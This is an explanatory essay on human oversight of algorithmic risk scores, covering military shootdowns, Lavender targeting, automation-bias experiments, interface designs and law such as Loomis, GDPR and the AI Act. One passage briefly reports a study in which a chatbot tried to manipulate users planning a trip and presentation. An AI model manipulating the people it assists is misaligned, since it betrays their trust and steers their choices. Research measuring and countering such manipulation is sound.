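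### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system had even less time and fewer ways to check. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported the following year that, as the plane descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they believed the missile was heading for them.

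This crew had little of what had helped the missile-warning officers. Their communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace picture that other units had. The lack of a reply was consistent with a missile, but also with a friendly plane whose identification equipment was faulty, which the inquiry thought the most likely explanation. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

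On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in his 2018 book *Army of None* how the system had reported a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a mixture of human and machine failures, made easier by the practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Real targets were also rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly planes in the air, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to kill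 someone.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would have been deadly if the missile had been real. Waiting is safer if someone else can tell the crew what is in the sky.

#### When the crew misread the screen

Crews can also make a fatal mistake when the machine's data are correct. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. According to the Navy's inquiry, though, the recorded data showed a plane that was climbing and sending a civilian code, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code. Under stress and expecting an attack, the crew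 seem to have misread the system, and they may not have distrusted it at all.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested a much safer version of the task in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden and shown for only 7 or 10 seconds.

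In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. These are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences such as age and education. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people with a little knowledge are overconfident about what AI can do, while those with more know when to question it.

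The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the article's title suggests. It includes every changed answer, even changes from wrong to right, so it shows who relied on the advice more but not whether they relied on it too much. The researchers also did not assign people to learn about AI, so something else about the most knowledgeable participants could explain their caution. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

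The advice was also right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing when the choice is between friend and enemy. Participants who ignored it therefore lost no accuracy, though they had no way of knowing this. If the advice had been good, ignoring it would have led to more wrong answers.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table's figures for AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

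| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues count the second row as automation bias. The difference between cadets and the public is too large to be chance, and it remained when they accounted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets would switch to its answer 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent.

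The researchers count the third row as algorithm aversion, and draw the doubtful conclusion that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The percentages are shares of 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, about as many as one would expect if the researchers had included every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the participant would already have given the right answer before the AI agreed, and would count as having rejected the advice even though there was nothing to change.

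The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the young people in the public sample. Petrov also considered how new his satellite system was. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain their results, but the study had no untrained cadets for comparison, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The study also did not test decisions under a real threat, since none of the participants thought that a missile was coming towards them.

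### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous intelligence officers, said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent were correct.

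According to the sources, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

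Much of this remains unverified. The army has not published the sample behind the 90 percent figure, and outsiders do not know what evidence the staff checked the names against or how many strikes followed from the lists. If the sample was representative, 10 percent of the 37,000, or 3,700 people, would have been wrongly marked, but this is not a count of people killed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report from December 2024, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Both accounts could be partly true if practice varied between units or changed during the war.

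If officers did spend 20 seconds on each name, their reason was different from that of the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who thought a missile would hit them within a minute or so. There is usually no such deadline for checking a list of suspected militants, so the time for review depends mainly on how many targets commanders want and how many people they assign to check them.

### Faster targeting

The American military uses the Maven Smart System to combine data from many sources and help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a team of 20 in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

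This could leave commanders more time to examine each target, or they could approve many more targets while spending the same time on each. Kahn and colleagues do not report how long reviewers spent on a target or how many they rejected, so we cannot tell from the speed alone whether human review improved or got worse.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier over the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. The crew had mistaken the planes for anti-ship missiles. Both people in the first plane ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found problems with the ship's identification systems, but also concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. It criticised the crew for not challenging the mistake forcefully enough. The ship therefore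 had better information, but it did not change the captain's mind in time.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of crisps as a weapon. Police pointed guns at Taki Allen, an unarmed 16-year-old student, then handcuffed and searched him.

People had already corrected the AI's mistake before the police came, although news reports presented the case as an AI error. Staff at Omnilert, the company that makes the system, looked at the image and forwarded it to the school district. The district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police for support.

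Omnilert's reviewers may have deferred to the system when they forwarded the image, or they may have left a doubtful case to the district. The district's reviewers rejected the alert, so making them more sceptical of the software would have changed nothing. The school needed a way to ensure that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, and that nobody called the police before checking for one. Allen said the police arrived about 20 minutes after he had finished his crisps, which was enough time to tell them that the alert had been cancelled.

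## Which designs help people use scores well?

Agencies that give their staff a risk score usually hope that staff and score together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that tested this in many fields. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the system's help.

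On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. An organisation that cared only about performance would therefore have done better, on average, by using the stronger of the two alone.

Whether combining people with AI improved results depended heavily on which did better alone. In one set of experiments, people used an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the system, so they would have done better to copy its answers. In identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the system, better than either achieved alone. Across all the experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were stronger,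 and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the system is wrong.

Risk tools usually predict violence somewhat better than unaided judgement, so threat assessment is probably more like the hotel review task than the bird task. An agency should expect a score to improve its officers' predictions, but it should not expect the officers to improve on the score unless they have good information that the tool lacks. The average may slightly understate the benefit of combining the two, though. Even if a person and a tool are equally good, one will score higher by luck in any one experiment, and the combination is then compared with that lucky score.

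Later evidence is mostly similar. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they excluded simple predictive models, so the data include nothing like ODARA.

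Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a combination needs in order to beat both parties. They describe each case with three digits, for the person's own judgement, the tool's output and the final decision, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. If the person never changes an answer that the tool agrees with, the requirements are

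P(101) > P(010) and P(011) > P(100)

In words, an officer is more accurate than the tool if she overrides it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. She is more accurate than she would be unaided if the tool leads her to abandon more wrong answers than right ones. A design helps if it increases the left-hand quantities more than the right-hand ones.

### Judging first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that force people to think before they accept advice. They asked 199 people online to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to click to see the suggestion, or wait for it to appear.

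These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation, though they still accepted some. People liked the most effective designs least, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy thinking hard. An agency's staff may therefore resent such a design, and those who most need help may benefit less than their colleagues.

Tests on other tasks have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study by Shrika Vejandla and five colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. *AI Watchdog* also reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A brief warning at the right moment cut the share of manipulative suggestions that people followed from 72 to 54 percent. When people also had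 to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit, though with 30 people in each group they could easily have missed a modest one.

The most relevant experiment on risk scores, by Fogliato and colleagues, found that people who predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested before seeing the score were no more accurate than people who saw it immediately. This may be because people judge the advice by whether it matches their first answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Similarly, the caseworkers in Douglas County looked for faults only in scores they disliked.

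Judging first is still worthwhile because an officer who writes "I can't tell" before she sees a score has recorded a doubt that she might not mention afterwards. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer. In one, they declined about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent, although it also made them override the advice more often and get more answers right.

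None of these experiments reproduces the stakes of the job. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) notes that participants' predictions do not have the real consequences for prisoners that professionals' decisions do.

### Explanations and warnings

Explaining an AI's answers does not always correct misplaced trust. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were favourable, doing the same for book reviews, and answering the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Participants with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

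The 2024 meta-analysis likewise found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis*, however, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' result, because anything that makes people agree more with a tool will help on average if the tool is better than they are.

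Explanations may do more good when they are easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve, with an AI that suggested an exit. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when checking them took much less work than solving the maze. A risk tool could make its explanations easier to check by linking each item to its source. If a man's score is high because of an assault in 2019, the officer can open the police report and see whether it is about him. A list of the weights the tool gives each item offers the officer nothing to check, though it may stop her from counting the same assault twice.

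A general warning is easier to provide. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. But earlier research found that instructions do not prevent automation bias, and a warning that makes people doubt everything could lead them to reject good advice.

### Showing a risk or recommending an action

The wording of the advice matters too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), clinicians and non-experts read descriptions of mental health crises and decided whether to call medical help or the police. Their decisions were unbiased without advice. *Just Following AI Orders*, the abstract of the same work, reports that both groups called the police more often for African-American people when a biased system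 recommended it.

Some participants instead saw only a flag when the system predicted a risk of violence, and otherwise saw nothing. MIT News reports that these participants kept closer to their own unbiased decisions. Albright's results from Kentucky are consistent with this, since a recommendation there changed judges' decisions even when they already knew the risk level.

This is one of the few design experiments to involve professionals and a task close to threat assessment. But it measured how far people followed a biased system, so advice that influenced them less was bound to look better. If the system had been more accurate than the clinicians, the flag's weaker influence would have led to avoidable deaths or loss of liberty in some cases. An agency should use a recommendation only if it has good evidence that following it leads to better decisions. Otherwise, it should show the risk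 and leave the choice of action to its staff.

A label can also influence people who read the file later. *Suicide Risk Assessments* argues that once a clinician records a patient as high risk, the category can anchor every later assessment. An agency could limit this by making the date of the rating and the facts behind it as prominent as the rating.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

A reader can tell from a score of 20 percent that the outcome is uncertain, but not how much the score would have changed if the developers had made slightly different choices. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured how much this second uncertainty mattered to admissions officers at a selective American university.

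The researchers built two models from the same kinds of facts, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each applicant. When the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

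The arbitrary choice of model therefore had little detectable influence. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, and the margin of error extends to about 1.1 percentage points, so the choice could still have raised some applicants' chances by a quarter. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and their own goals for the class to consider. Spanish police, who rarely change VioGén's rating, might respond very differently.

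Nobody in the experiment saw both scores or learned that the models disagreed, so it did not test a display of uncertainty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) comes closer. It compared AI systems that were each correct 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was more informative, people using it were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone. So before an agency displays a tool's confidence, it should check that the tool is wrong more often when its confidence is low. Otherwise, the display will direct officers to check the wrong cases.

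### Giving advice where people need it

Developers normally build a tool to make the best possible prediction for every case. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) shows that a different tool may be more useful to someone who already knows the answer to some of the cases.

In one online experiment, 1,083 people played a game in which each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. The two facts together determined whether the applicant was good. Everyone could see a chart of how this worked, which showed that every applicant for an engineering job was good. Participants needed the algorithm's help to judge applicants for sales and communications jobs.

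An algorithm that made the best prediction for all applicants recommended hiring type E, because at least half of them were good. But many of the good ones were engineers, whom participants would have hired anyway. Fewer than half of the type E applicants in sales and communications were good. A second version ignored the engineers and therefore recommended rejecting type E. Used alone, it would have been no more accurate than the first, but it was more useful to the participants.

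| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| Best prediction for all, but silent for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Sales and communications only, and silent for types B and C | 80.1% |

The first algorithm alone would have been right 76 percent of the time, so people using it only matched its accuracy. With every other version, people made significantly better decisions than either they or the algorithm could alone.

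Similarly, if police officers always recognise the danger when a man has bought a weapon and named a date, developers could build the tool from the remaining cases, in which officers are unsure. Officers might then make better decisions even if the tool's AUC across all cases fell. McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what their participants knew, but a police service would have to work out what its officers know from records of their judgements. The officers would also have to understand what the tool was for. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the estimates for that group were mostly too uncertain to show a benefit.

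The silent versions follow from McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier theory of judges who fear the consequences of defying a recommendation. If the tool makes no recommendation, a judge has nothing to defy and goes back to her usual threshold. She can also infer from the silence that the risk is somewhere in the middle. But withholding a score deprives her of information, so McLaughlin and Spiess propose it only for cases where the right recommendation is least certain.

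In threat assessment, a blank screen can be dangerous because an officer might read it as a sign that a man is safe. The students in the flight simulator similarly missed events that their computer aid did not announce. A message that the tool cannot help with the case would be safer than no message.

### Giving each case to a person or a tool

In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues reported an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the image. The researchers concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI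 or to a radiologist without its prediction.

An invented example with 1,000 reports to the police shows how such a division could help.

| Tool's score | Reports | Tool is right | Officer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low or very high | 600 | 92% | 80% |
| In the middle | 400 | 60% | 70% |

The tool alone would judge 792 reports correctly, and the officer alone 760. If the tool decides the 600 and the officer decides the 400 without seeing a score, together they judge 832 correctly. This gain depends on the officer being more accurate than the tool on the 400 reports in the middle, and cases that are hard for a tool are often hard for people too. If she were right about only 58 percent of them, the total would fall to 784, and the police would do better to leave everything to the tool. An agency has to measure how its officers compare with the tool on these reports before it divides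 the work.

Direct evidence is scarce. Researchers assigned parts of the work to people and AI in advance in only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the average gain was far too uncertain to rely on. *AutoAnalysis* found that dividing the work was associated with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it includes experiments in which people and AI did different parts of the same task rather than each handling whole cases.

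An X-ray contains most of what the AI needs, but a police report may include a decisive fact that no item on a form covers. So someone would need to read every new report for such facts before the tool took over the cases that seem easy.

### Letting a formula combine the judgements

An older alternative, from the actuarial tradition, is to have people supply judgements and use a formula to combine them. The model for this is a study in Meehl's book in which people read case files and gave ratings. The sum of their ratings predicted clients' progress better than the readers' own predictions did.

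Suppose an officer fills in a checklist and then, before seeing the total, rates how determined the man seems to harm his former partner, from 0 to 4. From past cases, developers have estimated this invented formula:

log odds of another assault = −2.5 + 0.3 × checklist score + 0.5 × officer's rating

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each checklist point multiplies the odds by about 1.35, and each point of the officer's rating multiplies them by about 1.65. The table shows the results for three men with a checklist score of 5.

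| Officer's rating | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 73% |

The officer's impression makes a large difference here, but only as much as past cases justify. If officers' ratings had been unrelated to later assaults among men with the same checklist score, the estimated weight on those ratings would have been close to zero. An agency therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether its officers have useful private information. With enough cases, it could give each officer's ratings their own weight, since some officers are better judges than others.

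If an officer sees the checklist total before she rates a person, her rating will partly repeat the total and add less to the prediction.

Consistent weights cannot correct biased ratings. In an experiment reported in *Bias is persistent*, 308 lay people applied an actuarial scale to a written criminal case. Irrelevant information changed their assessments, and arranging the facts by how well they predict reoffending did not prevent this. Precise definitions would probably help. "Has he named a time or place?" leaves less room for a bad impression to affect the answer than "How determined does he seem?", but it captures less of what the officer noticed.

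Officers who know the formula can also secretly override it by raising a rating to get the result they want. No formula of this kind will give proper weight to a fact as rare as a broken leg, so an agency would still need a way for officers to act on a decisive fact and record what it was.

Most of the evidence for mechanical combination comes from education, hiring and medicine. It should apply best to partner violence, where police see thousands of cases and can estimate the weights, and least to attacks on schools or public figures, which are too rare to estimate weights from.

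### What an agency can measure

An agency can learn how its staff use a score if it records four things in each case: the officer's judgement before seeing the score, the tool's output, the final decision and the outcome. Agencies often keep only the tool's output and the final decision, which show how often the two agree. Here are invented results for 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, using Campagner and colleagues' categories.

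| Own judgement | Tool | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 560 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 180 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 60 |

The officers alone were right 670 times, the tool 710 times, and the final decisions 720 times, so the combination beat both. The officers overrode the tool in the last two rows, 130 times in all, and were right in 70 of those cases, or 54 percent. Tossing a coin in each of the 130 cases would give at least 70 right answers about one time in five, so the agency would need several times as many cases to be confident that its overrides help.

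The outcomes will also be incomplete because an agency can't observe what a jailed person would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. If it counts only the outcomes it sees, it will check the overrides that released someone but not those that jailed someone. It can partly fill the gap by comparing stricter and more lenient officers, as researchers have done with judges.

Test cases give people feedback without the wait for real outcomes. Some airport X-ray machines insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag and immediately show the screener whether she caught it. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers kept spotting rare targets if they regularly had short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback.

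A written threat assessment rarely has such a clear answer. One outcome cannot show whether a probability was right, so an old case is a poor test of how well a reviewer judged the risk. Test cases are better for checking whether reviewers notice relevant facts and errors. An agency could plant a score based on another man's record, or omit a recent threat from the form but leave it in the file, and count how many reviewers notice. It would have to remove the planted case before anyone acted on it.

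Checking calibration requires only scores and outcomes, but many of each. Among 200 men with a stated risk of 20 percent, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 14 to 26 percent. A rate of 30 percent would be a strong sign that the tool understates the risk. The agency should repeat the check each year, and should also check its officers' estimates if they state their own probabilities.

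Holding individual reviewers accountable may not make their judgements more accurate. Ruscio (2000) tested 112 people on clinical predictions and found that accountability to others was unrelated to their accuracy, though in some conditions it improved how well their confidence matched their results. Requiring officers to justify every override in writing may discourage careless overrides, but on this evidence it won't help them judge which overrides are right.

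Feedback on outcomes has to cover many cases to be useful. If an officer overrides the tool 20 times in a year and is right 12 times, it is too early to praise her judgement, because guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Results pooled across the unit could be more reliable. They might show, for example, that of 80 men whom officers moved from low to high risk and left free, only 6 assaulted a partner. Feedback on a planted case can be individual and immediate, because it is clear whether the officer opened the police report and saw that it described a different man.

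## Does requiring a human decision protect people from bad scores?

Courts and legislatures have mostly allowed officials to use risk scores as long as a person makes the final decision. This requirement protects people from a bad score only if the decision-maker can tell that the score is bad and is willing and able to override it.

### A score with warnings attached

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the Florida dispute about racial fairness, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company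 kept secret, and that the court should have sentenced him as an individual.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered a COMPAS score. It held that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence. The court said the score would have raised constitutional problems if it had determined the sentence, so its use was lawful only because a judge made the decision.

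The court also required five written warnings in any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score:

- The company keeps the tool's weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating.
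- The developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These doubts are reasonable, but they give a judge little to act on. If she reads that nobody has tested the tool in Wisconsin, she still doesn't know whether it overstates or understates risk there, or by how much. She can ignore the warning or discount every score, including the accurate ones. A validation study would help her far more.

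*Loomis* requires judges to give reasons other than the score, which is easy to do. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but neither he nor the appeal court could check. The German experiment with loaded dice suggests that a number can shift a sentence without the judge noticing. To find out whether a score had influenced her, a judge would have to write down her intended sentence before seeing the score, which *Loomis* does not require.

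### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate directive for police and criminal justice prohibits such decisions unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

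Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that an agency can't avoid these rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying a clerk to approve every output. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

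The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation and the bank did not know the formula.

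The SCHUFA test depends on how much a score influences a decision rather than who signs it. This is more realistic, but influence is hard to measure. Spanish police rarely change VioGén's rating, for example, but they would often have reached the same rating without it. SCHUFA itself concerned credit and the GDPR, so it does not settle how courts should treat police scores under the separate Law Enforcement Directive.

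### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Act's preamble lists characteristics that should never be the only basis for a prediction, including nationality, place of residence, debts, type of car and number of children.

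ODARA includes an item about children, but police use it only after a reported assault or armed threat, and a paper checklist is probably not an AI system under the Act. The ban is aimed at something more like searching a whole city for future attackers using residents' addresses and debts. Because of the word "solely" in the ban, a system that also used earlier convictions might escape it, but would then face the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

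Those rules cover AI systems that police use to assess the risk that someone will offend or become a victim of crime. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect faults, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

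An agency can give an officer the authority to override a score and make her aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent that bias. The Act sets no standard for how many wrong outputs a reviewer should catch.

A single reviewer can't detect some faults in a risk tool. Suppose a tool gives a group of men a 40 percent risk of another assault when their true risk is 20 percent. An officer assesses 10 of these men in a year. Based on the tool, she should expect 4 to assault again, but only 2 do. She can't conclude much from this, because even if the tool were correct, 2 or fewer would assault again in about one year in six. An agency with records of 500 such men would expect 200 to assault again and find that about 100 did, a difference too large to be chance.

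As well as requiring human review, the Act requires developers to meet accuracy standards and monitor how their systems perform after release. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

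### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that such policies can do more harm than good.

Green begins with an assumption behind the policies, that people can detect and correct a tool's errors. Article 14 clearly relies on this assumption. The GDPR relies on it less, because the right to contest a decision has a purpose even if the first reviewer misses an error.

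He then argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption, since people follow bad advice, reject good advice and are poor at telling one from the other. Later research mostly supports him. In Angelova and her colleagues' study, for example, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm. But reviewers in court often fail by departing from good recommendations rather than by approving bad ones. His claim is also weaker where reviewers have their own access to the facts. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County had such access and limited the damage from faulty scores.

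Green continues that if reviewers cannot correct a tool, requiring them to do so protects nobody but still makes the tool look safe. An agency can answer every criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and it has less reason to test the tool before using it. *Loomis* fits this description well, because the court relied on a judge's discretion and a page of warnings to allow an unvalidated tool.

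This part of the argument is harder to prove because nobody knows which tools agencies would have abandoned if the law had not offered human oversight as a solution. A tool that predicts better than officials do alone may also leave people better off, even if no reviewer ever catches a mistake. Green's evidence therefore counts more against relying on oversight as a safeguard than against using scores.

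Finally, he argues that when a bad score leads to harm, the agency and the developer can blame the official who could have overridden it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest human in an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

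One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over. They made serious errors, but they had not designed a system that left them out of practice and then relied on them in the hardest situations. An officer who has a few minutes to approve a rating, and cannot see how the software produced it, is in a similar position if the woman is later killed.

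Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The plan would then need public approval through a democratic process.

### What a human decision can secure without adding accuracy

A human decision can be valuable even if it is no more accurate than the score. A defendant can ask a judge why she jailed him, tell her that she has another man's record, and appeal if her reasons are bad. Voters or superiors can remove an official who decides badly. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions.

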